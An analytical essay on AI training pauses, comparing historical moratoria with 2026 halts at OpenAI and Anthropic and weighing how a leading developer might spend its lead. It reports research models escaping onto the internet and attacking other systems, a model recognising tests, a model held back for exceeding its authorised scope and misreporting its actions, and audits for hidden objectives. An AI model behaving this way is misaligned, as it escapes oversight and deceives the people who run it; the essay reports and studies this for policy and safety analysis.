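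The Soviets gained a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing. On 2 March 1962, President Kennedy warned that another Soviet series might let them overtake the United States if the Americans stood still, though he did not claim that they had already done so. He also said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place, and he ruled out another "uninspected moratorium". The United States soon made up any ground it may have lost, carrying out 96 tests in 1962 to the Soviets' 79.

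The effect on safety was mixed. Three years with very little fallout were followed by two in which the powers released more explosive energy into the atmosphere than in all the years before the moratorium. Some of those tests would have happened anyway, only earlier, but the burst looks a lot like the hurried restart that critics of an AI pause fear. But the talks that began with the moratorium led to the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviets got their head start because they were readier to resume, so a country that pauses AI training should probably worry about its rivals' preparations as well as their compliance.

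### Embryonic stem cells, 2001 to 2009

On 9 August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Privately funded American researchers could still make new lines, and so could researchers abroad. Of the older cases, this is the closest to a partial pause by one leading country.

*An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found that the American share of papers in the field fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. American output rose, but output elsewhere rose faster. The falling share does not show that American policy was to blame, because new fields usually spread from the country where they began.

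In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern addressed this problem by tracking later research that cited the field's early papers. They compared American and foreign work after 2001 with what they would have expected without the policy. American research was 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank after that. In the terms used for AI, losing that share of two years' work is roughly like losing eight to ten months.

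The recovery came mainly from researchers at elite American institutions and from those who worked with foreign partners. They could presumably find other money more easily. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. The restriction therefore changed who was ahead within the United States as well as between countries, favouring the groups with the most resources. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

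South Korea seemed to take the lead in 2004 and 2005, when Hwang Woo-suk reported that he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos, results that investigators later found he had fabricated. Before the fraud came to light, American critics of the restriction cited his work as a sign that the United States was falling behind. A country under a pause has good reason to watch its rivals, and it may be quick to believe that they have caught up.

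Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research because he objected to destroying embryos, not because he thought the research was dangerous, so the case provides no evidence about safety. The limit applied to only one source of money and was much weaker than a ban. Even so, the United States, which was in the lead, lost most of a year's work, mainly at the beginning, before researchers had found ways to adapt.

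### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or easier to spread through the air. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause at first halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a special review for such proposals. By early 2019 they had approved two influenza projects, one in Wisconsin and one in the Netherlands.

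No one appears to have measured how the pause affected the American position, and with only 11 projects stopped, any effect would have been small. The definition of the banned work probably mattered more than the pause. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant under which the Wuhan Institute of Virology, working with the American group EcoHealth Alliance, made hybrid bat coronaviruses. The NIH could have used the grant to restrict work at a foreign laboratory, but it read its own rule narrowly.

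Influenza researchers had already voluntarily paused some of the same work. In January 2012 they announced a 60-day halt, which lasted a year. No one can say whether either pause prevented an accident. The lasting result was the review process, which applied only to research funded by the US government.

### The AI pauses of 2026

None of the AI halts in 2026 stopped everything at the company concerned.

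| Case | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government ban on Claude Fable 5, June | Access to one model | Anthropic's other models, and all its rivals | Anthropic was releasing a newer Fable by 1 September |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
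| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Other training and releases | Lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Sales and launches of other models | Restarted on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release of one model | A smaller model in the same series | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
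| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research, existing models | Due to end in January 2027 at the earliest |

The government's ban on Fable 5 differs from the other pauses because Anthropic did not choose it. Officials used export controls to cut off access about a week after the launch. Liron Shapira discussed the ban in June on a livestream published as *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*. By his account, officials kept changing their explanation, and Anthropic thought the jailbreak that worried officials was unremarkable. He called the process "a clown show" but welcomed the precedent, because nobody could now claim that the government couldn't stop an AI model.

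He is right about the precedent, but the ban is also a good example of a partial pause that falls on the wrong company, because it applied only to the developer with the highest safety grade. One of the hosts, Prakash Narayanan, mentioned complaints that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful. Anthropic could still train models during the ban, so it lost customers and revenue rather than research time. The ban was over by 1 September, when 9to5Mac reported the release of Fable 5.1 in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (September 2026).

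### OpenAI's summer halt

OpenAI's first halt came after the attack on Hugging Face, and the company described it in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

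On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on its upcoming Astra model because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

OpenAI had spent much of the summer partly stopped. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra and claiming first place. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports its claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones.

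The September launch shows that a developer with a nearly finished model can stop for a few weeks and still release it in time to compete. It isn't strong evidence that a short pause sets a developer back very little. The large runs that OpenAI held longest were for future versions of Astra, so any delay from holding them would show up in later models. The release also drew on years of earlier research.

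OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. The company estimates that its new monitoring, which is permanent, uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If OpenAI monitored all of its research this way, it would do about 17% less research with the same chips. That would slow progress by about 9%, or a little over a month in a year, under the square-root rule that roughly fits Parrack's estimate. This is an upper bound because the monitoring covers only some of the work, but it suggests that the safeguards could delay OpenAI as much as the halts did.

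Astra's safety results looked impressive on OpenAI's own tests. It refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap, based on the Hugging Face attack, that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 48% for Sol and again none for Astra on what seems to be a closely related test.

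The pause can explain only a little of the improvement. OpenAI attributes it to "several long-running alignment workstreams", some of them in pretraining, which must have begun well before July. Astra could also often recognise a test, which makes a perfect score on a trap less reassuring. The pause also interrupted some safety experiments until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, though it moved them ahead of other work.

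### The September halt and the missing Astra

About three weeks after the largest run restarted, another OpenAI research model got onto the internet during training, and the company stopped training again. OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to the Norwegian report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in Teknisk Ukeblad. The second escape, so soon after the first repairs, is the best available evidence that two weeks had not been enough.

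This halt was even shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, so the halt began on 20 September. OpenAI made the halt public around 25 September but did not announce the restart until 23 October. For three weeks after the restart, outsiders had reason to think that its most advanced training was still on hold. A rival that had stopped in response would have been waiting while OpenAI was already training again.

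During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company fixed the flaws and decided to train frontier models without internet access until its safeguards improved. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, so the work also made other people's systems safer.

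I think this is a clearer safety gain than anything from the summer, because the halt led directly to the search, which led to the repairs. Outsiders have not confirmed all of it. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, had found further holes in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the holes that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

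Customers would hardly have noticed the halt. OpenAI lists two launches during those 11 days: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. It said GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. These models were presumably finished or nearly finished before training stopped.

OpenAI lost time more visibly when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. The company had planned to release it in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then, OpenAI's best public model had gone 75 days without a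 successor, and customers had waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better one than they would have under the original plan.

OpenAI again claimed the lead when it returned. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI's caution that autumn had delayed a flagship by some weeks, but the one it eventually released was more dangerous by the company's own measure, as its first public model with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI research.

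### What Anthropic did

In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its summer halt, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. It argued that if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, it would not have to pause its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called the contrast between the companies a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

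At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed a partial halt of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, suspended the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier. An environment is a set of practice tasks with the tools and simulated systems a model needs to attempt them. The two companies may have acted more alike that summer than their public statements suggested. Anthropic had its own containment failures to deal with, so its halt is poor evidence that OpenAI's example persuaded it.

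The suspension did not stop Anthropic from releasing models either, since Fable 5.1 came out the next day. A suspension limited to certain environments slows training only in a few skills, especially hacking. That seems a sensible way to reduce the risk of accidents with little disruption. It would do much less to slow overall progress in capabilities, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much training the company's suspension displaced.

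Anthropic's November delay is more substantial because it affects pretraining. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company also postponed full internal use of one of its frontier models, which should slow research more directly than delaying its sale. Products now on sale are unaffected, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

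### Whether rivals slowed, copied or gained

No company publicly stopped because another had. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic came mostly after accidents of their own, though Amodei said the November delay was not a response to any incident. Rivals copied the language of pacing much more readily than they copied the pauses. OpenAI did set an example by the standard of Helen Toner, a former member of its board, who argued in August that pacing meant taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delaying for a fixed period.

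Pausing may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. A company that refuses to pause can lose researchers if enough of them are frightened by what they are building, although the usual assumption is that a company that pauses loses its best people to those that carry on.

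Anthropic probably gained a little while OpenAI had no new flagship, as Mowshowitz's preference for Fable 5.2 in mid-November suggests. But first place changes hands about every seven weeks. OpenAI's two halts stopped at least part of its frontier training for a total of 25 days, and a delay that short would be hard to distinguish from the usual changes even with perfect rankings. The claims at each launch also come from the companies themselves, based on tests they chose to report.

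Revenue is even less informative. OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders can't compare the weeks before and after a halt. Investors don't seem to have been put off. Bloomberg reported in November that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its stock market listing to 2027. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 by late November, but that was the week before it announced its delay. Neither company stopped selling anything during its pauses, so a large fall in revenue would have been surprising.

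### How far the older cases apply

Much less money was at stake in the older pauses. There was no recombinant DNA industry in 1974, and the gain-of-function pause affected a handful of publicly funded laboratories. Stem cells had commercial promise but few products. A frontier AI company that stops for a year could lose customers worth tens of billions of dollars, so its rivals have a stronger reason to keep going than any of those laboratories did.

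The cases differed even more in how easily outsiders could detect a restart. In 1961 other countries knew within hours or days that the Soviets had exploded a large bomb. When OpenAI restarted its most advanced training in 2026, there was no public confirmation for three weeks. The nuclear powers could each stop testing for years because a large violation would be obvious. AI developers can't count on noticing a violation unless inspectors are already inside the data centres.

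The funding cases have a different weakness as evidence. Researchers could continue with other money, and the stem-cell researchers who recovered fastest were at institutions that were probably best placed to find it. Under a law against frontier training, private money would not help a company inside the country. Over the same period, a real ban might therefore set a leader back by more than the eight to ten months that American stem-cell research lost. It might also set a leader back by less, because an American AI developer starts with far more compute than its Chinese rivals, whereas stem-cell laboratories abroad could do the work nearly as well.

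Anthropic's current delay should be somewhat more informative than the earlier halts, especially if the company extends it beyond January. It affects a whole generation of models, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have a nearly finished successor whose release would mask any ground it loses. The effect on its position will start to show only when that generation is ready, some time in 2027.

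## What the time gained is worth, and when to spend a lead

A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead to slow down, but this reduces the danger only if the extra months produce safety work that would otherwise come too late. Amodei wants to use the time to run the laboratories more carefully, align models better, learn what happens inside them (interpretability) and test them for longer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Others want time to protect model weights from theft and to pass laws. Some of this work takes weeks and some may take decades, and only part of it benefits from models stronger than today's.

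### Whether alignment research stalls without new models

Belrose predicted in 2023 that alignment research would stall during a pause because researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She pointed to the period before large language models, when researchers had little but theory to work with. *Pause For Thought* reports that she thought this research was worse than useless, because it left behind dead-end ideas that still confuse the field. Daniel Filan, another participant in the debate, objected that her main example, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had got some things right. Alexander concluded that Bostrom's theory was useful but that most of his practical speculation was out of date.

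Karnofsky took nearly the opposite view that autumn in *We're Not Ready*, writing that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment by studying the models they had. But he thought the field needed breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, and that even decades might not be enough.

Belrose's history is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers before 2020 had no capable language models, while researchers during a pause would still have the best existing ones. Her argument applies better to problems that existing models don't have. For instance, if models would hide their aims from their developers only once they were more capable than existing ones, nobody could study a real case until such a model existed.

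Amodei now agrees with Belrose about 2023 and with Karnofsky about 2026. In his September essay, he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models could not act coherently as agents or deceive or cheat much. He compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This account suits Anthropic, which spent the intervening years building such models, but the change is real. If a pause began today, researchers would have plenty to study, including a model that notices when it is being tested and agents that broke out of a sealed system and attacked other companies.

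More time with present models helps only if researchers can tell whether a model that behaves well is actually aligned. Belrose took the good behaviour of language models in 2023 as a sign that alignment was going well. Other participants answered that training a model to say nice things could produce one that behaves well towards people with power over it while having different goals.

### How fast safety work moves

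Anthropic described in 2025 how a developer might align a model by repeated attempts. The developer audits the model at several points in training, using many methods in parallel. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer tries to identify the cause, rewinds the later part of training as far as necessary and tries again, repeating this until the model appears well aligned. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes plans and tries to explain why the problem seems intractable.

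On this approach, extra months allow extra rounds. If each round took six weeks, a developer could fit four into six months. But more rounds don't help with a flaw that the audits miss, and a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one that has learned to pass the audits but is still flawed.

Two experiments from 2025 suggest how well the audits work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three found the goal. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to an AI agent. It succeeded 13% of the time alone, and 42% of the time when another program pooled the findings of many attempts. An agent can run many more investigations than a human team, which makes up for some of its failures.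 But the experimenters had planted the goal and could check the answer, which nobody can do with a real model that may be hiding something.

The evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. In September, OpenAI's agents took only days to find the weaknesses in its research systems. Engineers can check such a finding quickly because a break-out either works or it doesn't. AI systems are less helpful where nobody knows the right answer, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly underperforms on safety research tasks. Faster AI research may therefore speed up security repairs well before it does much for alignment.

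Meanwhile, AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. At those rates, if a safety method takes a year to develop, models will be about three times as capable at software development and five times as capable at cybersecurity by the time it is ready.

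A slowdown need not wait for the science to mature. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He wants companies to adopt rough safeguards early, notice what goes wrong and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. He suggests judging companies by how often they revise their policies and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions. A company could report on a pause in the same way, by listing the questions it meant to answer and saying afterwards which ones it answered.

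### Security, testing and law

Protecting model weights from theft does not require stronger models. Karnofsky expected good information security to take years to build up. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND report, thinks frontier developers are not on track to withstand a state attacker and would probably need help. The problem may already be urgent. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, offers no proof but thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the American government has.

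A company can improve its security without stopping training, but a delay helps because its defences improve before it has a more valuable model to steal. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic gave this reason in its 26 October prospectus for delaying a frontier training run by "more than a month". The post complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes Anthropic rescheduled something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Six weeks is long enough to fix particular security flaws but far short of the years Karnofsky had in mind.

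Testing a finished model may take only weeks, though it can't begin until the model exists. But Astra could often recognise the tests, Rodriguez reports, so more weeks of the same ones would not have settled whether it was safe. Researchers would need better tests, and nobody knows how long those will take to invent. Even a better test would help little if no result could stop the release. Mowshowitz notes that the major laboratories already test their models, and asks what would make the results binding. Lifland supports letting the government block dangerous models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that the government would have to make contested judgement calls.

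Passing laws doesn't require new models, but political institutions move slowly, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The new Congress meets in January. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto from President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so as many as 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin expects faster progress on narrower measures that both parties like, such as requiring companies to secure their weights before training more powerful models. He thinks some of these might get 70 to 90 Senate votes.

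A company that pauses alone gains time for security and alignment work, but it gives Congress hardly any more time to legislate. Legislators are trying to act before dangerous models exist anywhere, and the company's rivals would keep building them. Congress would gain time only if the slowdown covered most frontier development.

### How much time would be enough

Estimates of the time needed run from months to decades, partly because people have different goals.

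Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. This is because he doesn't believe that developers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. The AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, therefore depends on an agreement with China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the plan would pause frontier development for a couple of years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the pause is one part of a longer programme, which the group describes year by year up to 2040.

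Amodei asks for much less. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. This can be right only if researchers can learn most of what they need from present models, progress doesn't depend on a breakthrough that could take an unknown amount of time, and companies act on the findings. In November Amodei went further and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz takes him to mean that careful operation and moderate caution would be enough.

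Amodei's September estimate and Lifland's could both be correct. Suppose a year or two of work cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, and getting from 5% to below 1% took another ten years. Amodei would be right that the first year or two greatly reduced the risk, and Lifland would be right that making it very small took much longer. Their November disagreement is harder to reconcile, because both then had very small risks in mind.

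Even a year or two is much longer than any company has delayed on its own. Anthropic's six-week delay is 6% to 12% of that. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker, but he was comparing it with the few months separating American companies, not with the time needed for alignment.

Alexander is the most optimistic, giving a very good plan without a global pause at least a 90% chance of working. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander explains that he started from his overall 25% risk of catastrophe. He thinks a world in which companies carry out the plan very well would be much better than the one he expects, so he puts the risk there at a little less than half of that, or 10% to 12%. That leaves roughly a 90% chance of success. He reached this figure by adjusting a general impression, not by estimating how long any piece of research would take.

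It also depends on AI systems doing much of the work. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander assumes about a year in which AI advances by a full numbered GPT generation every few months, before any period in which such jumps take days. He asks how well the alignment problem would resist 10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century, rather than simply whether it is easy or hard. To fit that century into six months, the copies would have to work 200 times as fast as people. Someone would also have to recognise a correct answer when the copies produced one.

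Habryka does not believe a lead of six to 12 months could be enough. That view makes sense if AI labour cannot compress years of research into months, or if people can't trust AI systems to align their successors. He also objects to a few people building enormously powerful systems and betting everything on getting them right. A longer lead would address only the first objection.

Mowshowitz thinks the strategy might work but could fail in several ways. The approach may be unsound, or the labs may carry it out badly, which he thinks very likely given how they work now. They could also align their systems and still have no good plan for what to do with them. Extra months would help with careless execution only if the labs used the time to become more careful, and wouldn't by themselves produce that plan.

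Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, thinks that some problems other than AI takeover probably can't be solved without a pause of several decades. These include the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness, and concentration of power, which the economics of advanced AI may favour, possibly with no good solution. No developer's lead is close to that long. In 2023 Alexander doubted that even a total stop could last much longer than a few decades, because the most he could delay advanced AI in one forecasting tool, with drastic cuts to computing resources, was from 2040 to 2070.

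Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, suggests a way to keep people in control that doesn't depend on finishing alignment by a deadline. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Being Against Handoverism*, developers would use aligned AI systems to monitor misaligned ones and stay ahead of them. This would require capping the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that. If he is right, a single period of caution is worth little, because safety work has to keep pace with capabilities for as long as they grow.

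### Stopping now or waiting

The argument for delaying a pause is that safety researchers do better work with more advanced models. The "surgical" pause that Alexander described in 2023 would therefore begin just before AI becomes dangerous and last almost as long as the lead. If China were two years behind, he wrote, the right length would seem to be 1.9999 years. He also noted that people might not know when AI is about to become dangerous or exactly how long the lead is. Supporters of the surgical pause respond by being very conservative about both, stopping earlier than seems necessary and restarting while some of the lead is left.

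Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, prefer to prepare now and slow down only if automated AI research proves dangerous. Governments would set thresholds in advance, and a company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. One of their tests for any policy is whether it avoids systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries, as Herd worried a partial pause would. They also want to lengthen the American lead in the meantime, so that there is more of it to spend later. They remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

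Neither Lifland nor Amodei wants to wait until the last safe moment to pause. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, that moment would fall between March and September 2027, and a developer that wanted a margin for error would already have begun to pause.

Anthropic spent part of its lead late, when it held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026 because of the danger of hacking. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was useful because Mythos already existed, so organisations with early access could use it to find flaws before attackers had it, which they could not have done if Anthropic had stopped work a year earlier.

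The best time to pause therefore depends on how the time would be used. Work on security and law takes too long to leave for the last few months, and it doesn't need a stronger model. Alignment experiments and tests benefit more from a later pause. But companies may find it hardest to stop when they are closest to a valuable breakthrough. OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had both promised to slow down when the time was right, and in 2023 Alexander found the promises believable to varying degrees. A developer that puts off slowing down is relying on its future managers to resist a stronger temptation than its current managers face.

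### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, close to the American lead over China in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Suppose also that a month of safety work is worth one unit with today's models and two units with the models available in a year, which will also be dangerous enough to justify a stop. All the figures except the lead are invented.

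If the leader stops now for six months, it gets six units and ends up level with its rival. If it waits a year before stopping and still has its full lead, it gets 12 units. The table shows what it gets if something goes wrong while it waits.

| What happens during the year | Lead left to spend | Safety work it buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6 months | 12 units |
| Leaked methods bring the rival two months closer | 4 months | 8 units |
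| AI research tools double both developers' speed | 3 months | 6 units |
| Both the leak and the doubling | 2 months | 4 units |
| A thief takes the leader's newest weights | None | None |

Faster AI-driven research shortens the lead only if the rival speeds up at the same time as the leader. A rival that is six months behind and has to wait until its own models are good enough still reaches each level six months after the leader. But if it can rent or copy the leader's research tools, it covers six months of ordinary progress in three months. A leader that wants to save its lead therefore has a strong reason to keep its best research models to itself.

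With these numbers, waiting is better if more than three months of the lead survive on average. If the only threat is a theft that wipes out the whole lead, the leader needs a better than even chance of avoiding it for the year. That requires a risk of theft below about 5.6% a month, or about 2.8% a month for a two-year wait. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies is likely to know the true figure, but developers that can't yet withstand a state attacker have little reason to assume it is that low.

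The leader could also spend part of its lead now to protect the rest. Suppose the risk of theft is 8% a month. The lead has only a 37% chance of surviving the year, so waiting is worth 4.4 units on average, less than the six units from stopping now. If the leader instead stops for one month and halves the risk by improving security, the remaining five months have a 61% chance of surviving and are worth 6.1 units on average. One month is probably too short to halve the risk of theft by a state, but the example still shows why security should come early, since it protects the time the leader hopes to use for everything else.

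A country may also be able to rebuild a lead it has given up. Parrack estimates that a leading American company does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that speed, an American company whose Chinese counterpart had caught up would need a little under seven months to get six months ahead again. Drafting would slow it down, and is presumably why the American lead hasn't grown steadily already. But the lead might well return towards its usual size after a pause, as long as the pause ended well before models became dangerous. An early national slowdown would therefore do less lasting damage to the lead than the table implies. A single American company that paused would be much less able to rebuild its lead, because its nearest rivals also have plenty of compute.
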